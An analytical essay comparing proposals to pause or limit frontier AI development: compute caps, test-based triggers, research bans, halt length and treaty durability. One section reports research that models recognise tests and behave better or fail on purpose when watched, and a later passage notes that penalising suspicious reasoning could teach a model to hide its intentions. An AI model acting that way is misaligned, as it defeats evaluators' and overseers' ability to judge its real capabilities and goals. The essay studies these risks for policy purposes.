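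Barten suggested 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000, as an acceptable risk of losing control. He said society accepts the same level of risk for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI escaping human control. The institutes would have to rely on judgment, even if the treaty set a precise number.

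The treaty also contains two standards of proof. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next sentence, governments must act if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. The first standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the second puts it on the inspectors. If nobody understands a model well, the first leads to a pause, while the second lets training continue.

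Barten trusts the institutes because they are public bodies, independent of the companies, and have experience in testing models. But an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. The Chinese government, for example, would have to believe an American institute that cleared an American model. Barten's article mentioned a Chinese institute, but Scholefield and colleagues found in 2025 that China had no official one, only five organisations that together did similar work.

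### When a model recognises the test

Scholefield and colleagues themselves call AI testing an immature science. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers can't foresee every way a model might cause harm.

The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for instance, is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. He would prefer experiments that leave little room for argument, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs with AI can complete the work.

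Righetti's reasoning depends on models trying their best when tested. A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose or behave well only until the test ends. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. In the same year, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. Models have become much more capable since then and are probably better at spotting tests.

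This evidence makes reassuring test results less reliable, and the treaty relies on such results to justify letting development continue. It does not show that a model has concealed a catastrophic ability from an institute.

Supporters of the treaty can reply that tests are only one input. Inspectors could also train a model further to bring out abilities it had held back, study its internal workings while it answers, demand a safety case, and look at how the company behaves. Dario Amodei says in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risk of losing control depends partly on how carefully a company trains a model and how well it can examine the model's internal workings. Mowshowitz's review of the essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), lists testing as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside evaluators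 with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

This is a good reply as far as the method goes, but the other evidence can be ambiguous too. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, used internal company evidence to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check the published conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A public institute with legal powers would not need a company's permission to share its findings with other governments, but it would face the same uncertainty.

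Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first, largest stage of training and does not depend on how the model acts in a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on this measure. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate than an exam score. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss any danger that came from that stage.

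Aguirre objects to building a system first and judging it afterwards. By then its developer has spent a lot of money and wants to use it, and somebody may steal or leak it. Frequent inspections during training would catch some problems earlier, though a sudden breakthrough of the kind Barten fears could happen between inspections.

A pause triggered by test results has a political advantage over the four main plans, because governments can sign up without agreeing that the danger is close. But its safety depends on which standard of proof the institutes apply. The stricter standard would stop frontier training almost at once, much as PauseAI wants, while the looser one might trigger the pause too late.

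### A limit on running as well as training

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets its limits in advance. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s working as one system. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about the speed of 1,000 H100s. Security features built into chips would enforce both limits, which governments could adjust.

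The four main plans have no such cap on how fast a model can run. Aguirre wants one because people cannot supervise a system that thinks much faster than they do. He compares the task to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive. A speed limit would also restrain AI research by existing models, which a training threshold does not limit. It would rule out Plan A's hoped-for workforce of a billion fast AI researchers, at least as a single connected system.

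The limit's practical effect depends on the model. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so the limit would let it work about 30,000 times as fast as a person. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a test where people need 10 to 100 seconds, so the limit would hold it to roughly human speed. But the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls over time. A later model about as good as GPT-4 needed only a tenth as much, so a fixed limit would soon allow speeds that Aguirre considers unmanageable.

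His method of counting is stricter than the usual one. The total for an answer includes all the computation that could have influenced it, such as the original training, any later training and the work of other models that produced training data. A company that trained a small model on a larger one's output would have to count the computation for both. Successive runs on the same model would also add up, unlike in MIRI's draft.

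The count resets only when a person significantly changes the inputs. Taken literally, this rule would severely restrict autonomous AI. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a system that kept building on its own results would reach its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, even if its training had used no compute. If it wrote its successor's code without much human help, the successor's count would start from the original system's total. Regulators would have to decide how much human help is enough to reset the count, and a company could be tempted to hire someone to make trivial edits.

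The training limit has proved loose. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, it exceeded every known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, had appeared only the month before. The online chapter *How to not build AGI* still gave the same limit in April 2026. According to McCandlish, most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of it. In an online discussion of his disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a participant guessed that Anthropic's next very large model would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the limit would first affect Anthropic in 2027.

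Better methods have loosened the limit further. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what would have taken about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote. He foresaw that governments might have to lower the limit. To restrain today's developers, they would probably have to cut it at least tenfold.

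### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre doesn't expect the caps to do everything. They are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that AI powerful enough to cause a disaster could stay below them. For that he relies on liability and licensing, aimed at systems that combine three properties:

- autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without much supervision;
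- generality, the ability to do and learn many kinds of task;
- intelligence, performance at the level of human experts.

People are so effective because they have all three, and an AI that matched them in all three could replace them outright. A system that lacks any one of them is easier to keep as a tool. AlphaFold lacks generality, as does a self-driving car, which acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre thinks such tools, used by human scientists and doctors, could provide almost everything people want from AI. He claims only that people can manage these tools, as they manage chainsaws, and not that the tools are harmless.

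| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on harm, including a permanent off switch |
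| Above either compute limit | Banned | Banned until an international agreement raises the limit |

Because licensing laws take years to write, Aguirre would start with liability. Anyone responsible for a system strong in all three would be liable for any harm it causes, even without proof of fault, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

The main difficulty is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. His definition of autonomy therefore covers systems that somebody could easily make autonomous. He classed GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, and o3 as expert. The coding agents that companies now sell carry out long tasks by themselves and arguably have all three properties. Their developers would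 need approval before training and would have to guarantee safety before release, which nobody yet knows how to do. The licensing rules might therefore have kept many of 2026's models off the market, even though the compute limits would have allowed most of them.

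## What each plan would allow and forbid in the same cases

For a large new model, MIRI's plan is the strictest of the six because of its low training limit, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the mildest. The order changes for a chatbot already on sale, a research paper or a company's coding agents.

| Plan | New general model, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Further training of an existing model, 10²³ FLOP | Public use of today's models |
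|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Banned unless its safety is guaranteed | No specific rule; the ban seems to apply if the model is already beyond GPT-4 | No rule on models already released |
| MIRI | Banned | Allowed with approval; anything larger is banned | Allowed |
| ControlAI | Needs a licence and a safety case | No FLOP limit; approval is automatic unless capabilities rise significantly | Needs a safety case, which no general model has |
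| Plan A | Banned during the opening stop, later allowed under a joint ceiling | Unclear during the opening stop, later allowed under the ceiling | Allowed |
| Conditional treaty | Allowed unless it fails inspection | No specific rule; the institutes decide how to count compute | No rule; inspections take place during training |
| Aguirre | Allowed if reported; the most capable kind also needs approval | Allowed; the compute counts towards the model's total | Allowed up to a speed limit, though licensing may apply |

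| Plan | Narrow medical model | Paper that makes training ten times cheaper | Company using AI agents for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Allowed if small; needs a permit above a billion parameters | Allowed at first; possible limits on publication later | No rule on use, but agents that write code might not get a release permit |
| MIRI | Allowed; needs approval above 10²² FLOP | Banned | Agents allowed, but not for banned research |
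| ControlAI | Allowed if bounded | No rule; the regulator's board could lower its thresholds | Banned if the agents help considerably |
| Plan A | Allowed after the opening stop | Publication required; governments may ban the method's use | Allowed at a limited speed, with the research published |
| Conditional treaty | Allowed; inspected if above the threshold | No rule | No rule |
| Aguirre | Allowed, possibly with a safety case | No rule; governments could lower the limits | Allowed within the compute limits; capable agents need approval |

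All six plans could allow the medical model. They differ most on the new general model. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is twenty times MIRI's limit, twice PauseAI's and a fiftieth of Aguirre's. ControlAI's regulator could license it, but only if the developer produced a kind of safety case that nobody has yet made for a general model. Plan A has no fixed limit, because the United States and China would set the limit together and keep raising it.

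The further training run is exactly at MIRI's limit, so officials could approve it but not a larger one. It would add 1% to the compute of a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. No other plan sets a separate figure for later training. Under Plan A, as Planned Obsolescence describes it, anyone could run roughly any experiment that an AI company's own researchers can, including fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

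MIRI's plan is more lenient than PauseAI's or ControlAI's towards models people already use. Someone who mainly wants to keep a favourite chatbot would have a better chance under MIRI's plan, even though it sets the lowest training limit.

A method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold would be a somewhat bigger advance than the Transformer, which cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2. MIRI's plan would forbid the discoverer to publish the method, while Plan A would require publication. Publication would let developers do the equivalent of ten times as much training under any limit set in FLOP. It would not loosen PauseAI's test of expected capabilities or ControlAI's bans on what AI systems do.

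Companies already use agents for AI research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". His condition is closer to Plan A's limit on speed than to ControlAI's ban. ControlAI's wording might stop agents from doing alignment research, since making a model safer arguably improves it. Plan A depends on agents doing that research.

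### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Ordinary research would gradually produce the same gain that the tenfold paper would bring at once. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 / ln *g* years, or about 2.1 years when *g* = 3. At that rate, by January 2029 a 10²⁴ FLOP limit that took effect in December 2026 would allow a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is the threshold for PauseAI's ban.

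How much this matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need, which nobody knows. For illustration, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review puts the training of Agent-5, the fictional successor to Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, at 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40,000 times MIRI's limit.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ | Time until it does the work of 4 × 10²⁸ |
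|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 40 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.6 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. The 60-fold rate is the high estimate that MIRI published. ControlAI wants a halt of twenty years, and MIRI wants one of possibly decades. Only the lowest rate in the table would keep a fixed limit below the Agent-5 mark for that long, and research would probably have to slow a great deal to reach that rate.

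Training also gets cheaper because chips get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, on top of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together, these would cut the cost of training a given model 3.9-fold a year, or tenfold in 1.7 years. A FLOP limit doesn't need adjusting for cheaper chips, since it counts operations rather than dollars, but cheaper chips let more people afford a run of any given size. The paper concludes that inspectors must either monitor a lot of compute from the start or keep adding to what they monitor.

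A compute limit would still be useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold each year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. With compute frozen and methods improving at the same rate, the five-year gain would be 243-fold. That is still a large gain, but a government could reasonably accept the reduction and deal with the remaining growth later.

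Methods might also improve more slowly under a limit. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that improvements of this kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute.

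If only the other 12% carried over to small runs, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.14-fold, and a tenfold gain would take more than 17 years. That is an extreme case, and the slower rate is more relevant to small hidden clusters than to permitted runs at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from many innovations that work best at scale. The evidence is also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models' test scores, had too little data from training runs of different sizes to check for the effect.

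Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This favors plans that limit chips and leave research unrestricted, but their model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A compute limit is therefore more likely to work before AI agents can do most AI research than afterwards.

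### Cheaper use and faster pretraining

Two analyses from autumn 2026 show even faster change, although neither measures how much less compute training needs each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

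This is the price of using AI. Better methods, cheaper chips and competition between sellers all lower it, so the formula for a training limit should not use 13. One reader pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the fall. Another expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because people still have to check it and agents often have to try again.

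The finding matters most for companies that use agents to do research. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy 169 times as much work of the same quality after two years, and a limit on training would not directly prevent this. The rate under a halt would probably be lower, because some of the savings come from newer models that a halt would prevent, and because Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at 4.7-fold a year, the cost of research by agents would fall more than twentyfold in two years. Letting companies keep using existing models, as MIRI's plan does, would therefore become riskier over time. ControlAI's ban, Plan A's limit on the speed of automated research and Aguirre's cap on running speed all deal with the problem more directly.

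The other analysis uses figures for 13 OpenAI models from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Each model had to predict text from OpenAI's own code that it had not seen in training. The measure, log-perplexity, is a form of pretraining loss, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

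If better methods caused most of this fall in loss, the lower rows of the table would look more realistic and MIRI's case for restricting research would be stronger. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, which a compute limit would stop, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, brought two years of research together at once. OpenAI could next put its accumulated chips to work. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four.

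This explanation would support critics' concern about hardware overhang. OpenAI never stopped work, but a two-year delay in one part of it may have been enough to cause a sudden jump. After a ten-year halt, developers might have far more unused chips and ideas to draw on. A government that followed PauseAI's or MIRI's plan would therefore have good reason to lift the restrictions gradually.

The same figures also suggest that training after pretraining should have its own limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on pretraining alone would have missed most of that progress. MIRI's separate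 limit on later training would have caught at least the larger runs.

The data have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Still, unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would not loosen as pretraining methods improved.

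### Ban the research or publish it

None of the groups compared here thinks a fixed compute limit will last forever. MIRI would protect the limit by banning research, PauseAI would later add limits on publication, and the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish.

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about the steady threefold gain, which would give governments plenty of warning. They mention one kind of advance that no cap on new training runs would stop, a discovery that makes existing models far more capable through fine-tuning or extra compute when they are used. They hope a ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it might have to be somewhat broad within the field.

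PauseAI's position is a compromise with a timing problem. PauseAI writes that jumps in capability "can happen at any time", yet it lists limits on publication among the policies to consider later. A method published in the first year of a pause would still be in circulation by the time governments restricted it.

The AI Futures Project expects important methods to leak no matter what governments do, so it relies on openness to expose dangerous ones early. In the scenario, the governments also encourage companies to look for improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises, software tailored to particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale.

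METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic shows the difficulty with both approaches. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing the evidence would have helped the public judge how close an intelligence explosion was, but also helped Anthropic's rivals cause one.

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, the critic who sided with MIRI on publication argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that if they published it, controlling giant data centres would no longer help. He proposed security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and a constant presence of Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese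 ones. He cited as a precedent the secrecy the United States has imposed on military radar since the Second World War.

One participant objected that a small laboratory was unlikely to find such a method, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another asked how the deal could survive if both governments knew the algorithm and could each run it in secret. The critic had no solution for that case, but he thought secrecy would mainly buy time and preferred the delay it would bring. He put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm.

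In the LessWrong thread started by thezvi, someone defended Plan A by arguing that sudden leaps in design that work with little compute have been rare. He would worry more if Plan A put much more effort into finding them. Plan A arguably does, because the world's compute grows a hundredfold in the first three years of the deal and a vast workforce of AI researchers becomes available later. Most of that effort is supposed to go into alignment, but regulators would have to keep it there. A tenfold improvement in training efficiency would also be more dangerous after that growth, because developers would then have a thousand times the effective compute they had at the start.

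It is also unclear how governments would respond to the paper. Planned Obsolescence quotes a passage from the scenario in which they "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, supports open AI science but objects that the plan has no procedure for making such decisions.

Which plan's rule is better depends largely on how much computing power the next discovery needs. If a method needs an enormous cluster, publishing it would do little to help a covert project, and MIRI's ban would sacrifice scientific freedom for a small gain in safety. A method that works on a few dozen chips would be dangerous to publish, and the scenario itself acknowledges that nobody could undo the release of a new approach to AI. Regulators may not know how much computing power a method needs until someone tests it at several scales, so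 a confidential review before publication would be safer than Plan A's immediate disclosure and less drastic than MIRI's ban.

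## How long the halt lasts and what would end it

Better methods let developers do more with the same compute each year, so a compute limit would restrict them less and governments would find a halt harder to maintain the longer it lasted. Even so, only Plan A has people building superintelligence within about a decade of the deal.

| Plan | Planned length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | No end date, possibly permanent | Guaranteed safety and strong democratic control |
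| MIRI | Potentially decades | Governments are satisfied that the dangers are under control; no set test |
| ControlAI | Twenty years without superintelligence | Scientists can measure and predict intelligence, which would permit stronger AI but still not superintelligence |
| Plan A | About ten years, including a pause at the level of top experts | Very high confidence in alignment |
| Plan S | At least three to five years without progress, then slower growth than in Plan A | Governments have worked out how to resume safely |

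Scher and colleagues give "potentially decades" as a length to prepare for, not a minimum. MIRI accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it wants governments to plan for a long one because five years might not be enough and leaders can always end a long halt early. Plan A's ten years are flexible too, since the pause at expert level can continue if alignment is still unsolved.

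### The case for finishing within a decade or two

Scott Alexander gives the fullest argument for a short halt on Astral Codex Ten. It rests on four premises:

1. Agreements break down. If the parties do nothing useful for fifty years, the deal will probably collapse and leave everyone back in the race.
2. Hidden projects advance. A country that concealed a small share of its chips could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.
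3. Chips and methods improve. Once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, anyone could hide one, and countries that don't trust each other can no longer check compliance.
4. Other dangers continue. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen while people wait for AI that could have helped prevent it.

None of these premises implies ten years in particular. Alexander thinks the first means people should finish within a decade or two, the third allows a few decades, and the fourth allows "decades and not centuries". ControlAI's twenty years would fit the argument nearly as well as Plan A's ten.

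Two of the premises also depend on which plan governments choose. Under Plan A, a hidden project can read the methods that legal companies publish, whereas under a research ban it would have to discover more of them itself. In the scenario's version of Plan S, which Hamamoto summarises, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold, so thirty years would bring no more progress than three years do now. Alexander objects that stopping progress completely might require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown.

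The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise. Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's six authors, gives a 35–40% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, with wide error bars. Friedman quotes the authors' ten-year estimate as 48%. If both estimates are right, most of the risk falls in the first five years, and a deal that survived them intact would have only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five.

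One reason for the improvement is that AI is supposed to help keep the deal stable. By 2037 in the story, AI has produced reliable lie detectors, and a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* describes international agreements as "more stable than ever, because it's so hard to cheat". Lifland therefore guesses that a shutdown would be more fragile than Plan A. He is not confident, because AI progress could also destabilize the deal.

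If the risk stayed at its lower level after the tenth year, the deal would have roughly a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years intact and a one-in-four chance of lasting thirty. These estimates rest on rough guesses, but anyone who accepts those guesses has good reason to hurry.

### How long arms treaties have lasted

Alexander's main precedent is the pair of START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The first took effect in 1994. Russia suspended its part in the second, New START, in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* concludes from this that treaties can't last forever, and that it is better to build superintelligence early under good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

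But both treaties had end dates from the beginning. The first was to run for fifteen years, and New START for ten, with a single extension of up to five. The arrangement broke down because Russia suspended New START and the two countries failed to agree on a successor. Before that, it had continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, months after signing the first treaty. Together, the two treaties lasted long enough to cover ControlAI's twenty years.

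Alexander's other example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, supports his argument better. The deal relaxed sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left in 2018 after a change of president, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Senate had never ratified the deal. Plan A's 2029 agreement would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a thirty-year halt would have to survive seven.

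Other Cold War agreements lasted about as long as START. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up most defences against each other's missiles, held from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1988 to 2019, though in its final years the United States accused Russia of violating it.

Some treaties have lasted longer. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. Neither is a close match for an AI halt, because countries had little to gain from militarising Antarctica and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. A treaty can also stay in force while a member violates it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

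The record therefore suggests that rivals can keep a demanding agreement for two or three decades, but not that they can keep one indefinitely. The sample is small, and a government would gain more by cheating to get superintelligence than by cheating to get a few more missiles. But as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, AI would be far more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. A government that fears its own AI therefore has less to gain by cheating.

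In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one participant doubted that fear would be enough. He argued that more fearful governments would just agree on a lower ceiling, and each would still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

### The case for waiting decades

Supporters of a long halt start from the difficulty of alignment. MIRI argues that nobody can be confident about a solution to such a hard problem, and that even a quick solution would leave governments to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which would also take years.

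Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He thinks aligned AI may carry a "safety tax", just as seat belts and airbags make a car cost more, and that part of the tax would be extra development time. His hope of finishing within ten years depends on a vast workforce of honest AI researchers, which MIRI's supporters object to.

Lifland argues for using such AI because the deal is fragile. If it collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would have had three years of alignment research and better decision-making with the help of improving AI, while people under Plan S would have had the same time but done much less useful work.

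Critics of Plan A answer that the work might be less useful and the risk greater than they seem. One critic doubts that today's AI is good, or becoming good, at the parts of alignment research that limit the field's progress. He also points out that the safeguards would have to work for years at dozens of companies. For example, a company might penalise a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

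Another critic thinks Plan S is much easier to carry out. It forbids training anything new until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea, while Plan A's regulators must keep telling good safety arguments from bad ones as companies press ahead. Lifland grants that a catastrophe caused by scaling up too quickly is more likely under Plan A. According to Hamamoto, Lifland's median estimates in the scenario's supplements are a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under a full-speed race.

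If the deal were very unlikely to fail, Lifland would rate the two plans about equal, with Plan S possibly better. He would still aim for superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of other dangers, such as pandemics and covert projects. So for him the length of the halt depends largely on how durable the deal is. Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI to settle on wrong answers about alignment, would have reason to prefer even a fragile shutdown.

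A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion adds a more hopeful reason to wait. He thinks the world may improve as much in the next hundred years as Europe has since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are today, he would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development.

### Using the time to make people smarter

A long halt is more attractive if people have a use for the time. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why Plan S left out human intelligence enhancement, which could mean changing the genes of embryos or connecting brains to computers. The reader said the extra decades would be for enhancement, in reply to the objection that nobody would know what to do with them. He argued that humanity shouldn't build superintelligence at its present level of understanding, just as people shouldn't make an irreversible decision while drunk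 or tired.

He imagined shifting everyone's IQ up or down by three standard deviations, or 45 points. If people were that much less intelligent, they would probably never notice the danger, but if they were that much more intelligent, they might see options nobody has thought of yet.

The author who replied thought enhancement mattered less than this. The world could become better prepared in other ways, for example if developers had to prove their systems were safe, or if reliable lie detectors became common. Enhancement could also backfire, not only by speeding up the race but in other ways, since brain implants might drive some users slightly mad. The reader expected most enhanced people to want to stop the race.

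The author also had a small group of geniuses in mind at first, while the reader meant the whole population. The author's estimate that a general rise would take at least forty years is a strong objection to the reader's version, but a weaker one to using enhancement for alignment research, which might need only a few hundred exceptional people.

But producing even a small group would take a long time. Another participant thought that genetic methods applied before birth would very likely add 30 IQ points in the first generation, and quite possibly 45 to 90. Someone who co-wrote an earlier essay on editing adults' genes said it had been far too optimistic. He now thinks the adult version needs major breakthroughs, while changing embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. If the first such children were born in the mid-2040s, they would start doing research around 2070.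 That is too late for Plan A or ControlAI's twenty-year halt, but it would fit a halt of the length Lifland would consider if the deal were secure.

### Does MIRI's plan have a way out?

Supporters of a shorter slowdown complain that MIRI's plan has no way to end the halt. One defender replies that MIRI does want people to build superintelligence eventually, after much more preparation. The treaty version of the plan creates an international body that can change the rules and could approve new training once researchers had a convincing argument that it was safe. The defender says anything more specific would be guesswork, better left to people who will know more.

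An advocate of Plan A objected that if the body starts approving more capable systems, the world is back in something like Plan A, but after the research ban has slowed practical work on safety. Another defender of MIRI answered that researchers who were stuck could apply for more computing power. Independent experts would check that they needed it, and the body could then provide a data centre for that group alone.

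The reply shows that governments could end the halt, but doesn't specify what evidence should persuade them to. Without a test, impatient governments could end the halt too early or cautious ones could refuse to end it at all, though it may be sensible not to fix the test decades in advance. The lack of a test matters more under the later agreement, which gives most of the control to the US and China, because they might disagree about whether the halt should end.

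Plan A is only somewhat clearer about its exit. It describes the stages in detail but has no formal procedure for deciding when alignment is good enough. Responding to this complaint under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Plan A co-author said that countries would have to "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis", and invited critics to propose something better. Plan A does have the advantage that its regulators would spend years judging increasingly capable systems, while MIRI's officials might have to judge their first one after decades with little practice.

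### If the deal breaks down

The longer a halt lasts, the more hardware overhang can build up and the more dangerous a collapse of the halt could be. One reader noticed that Plan S, as sketched in the scenario, seems to let chip factories expand and chip research continue. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, as it did before 2021, it would grow about 4,000-fold in thirty years. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. By that rule, a 4,000-fold increase would shorten a year-long explosion to about a day.

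Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, in which each side's new data centres are placed where its rival could destroy them. The project's summary for policymakers, added in September 2026 and quoted by Hamamoto, recommends "self-destruct switches on datacenters". Even if the destruction worked perfectly, it would return only the hardware to its earlier level, because people would still have the published algorithms and the alignment research.

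Friedman expects vulnerable data centres to make a crisis worse. Countries with nuclear weapons hidden in submarines can wait, because they could still retaliate after an attack. A data centre within easy reach of an enemy is worth seizing or sabotaging first, and a false alarm could lead its owner to destroy it for nothing. Davidson doubts that either side would destroy such valuable property after a real violation, so the scheme looks unreliable whether or not a violation has occurred.

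The stronger version of Plan S would instead dismantle chip production. Its advocate in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposes destroying chips, factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to make those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge was lost. He therefore expects a recovery to take 10 to 20 years.

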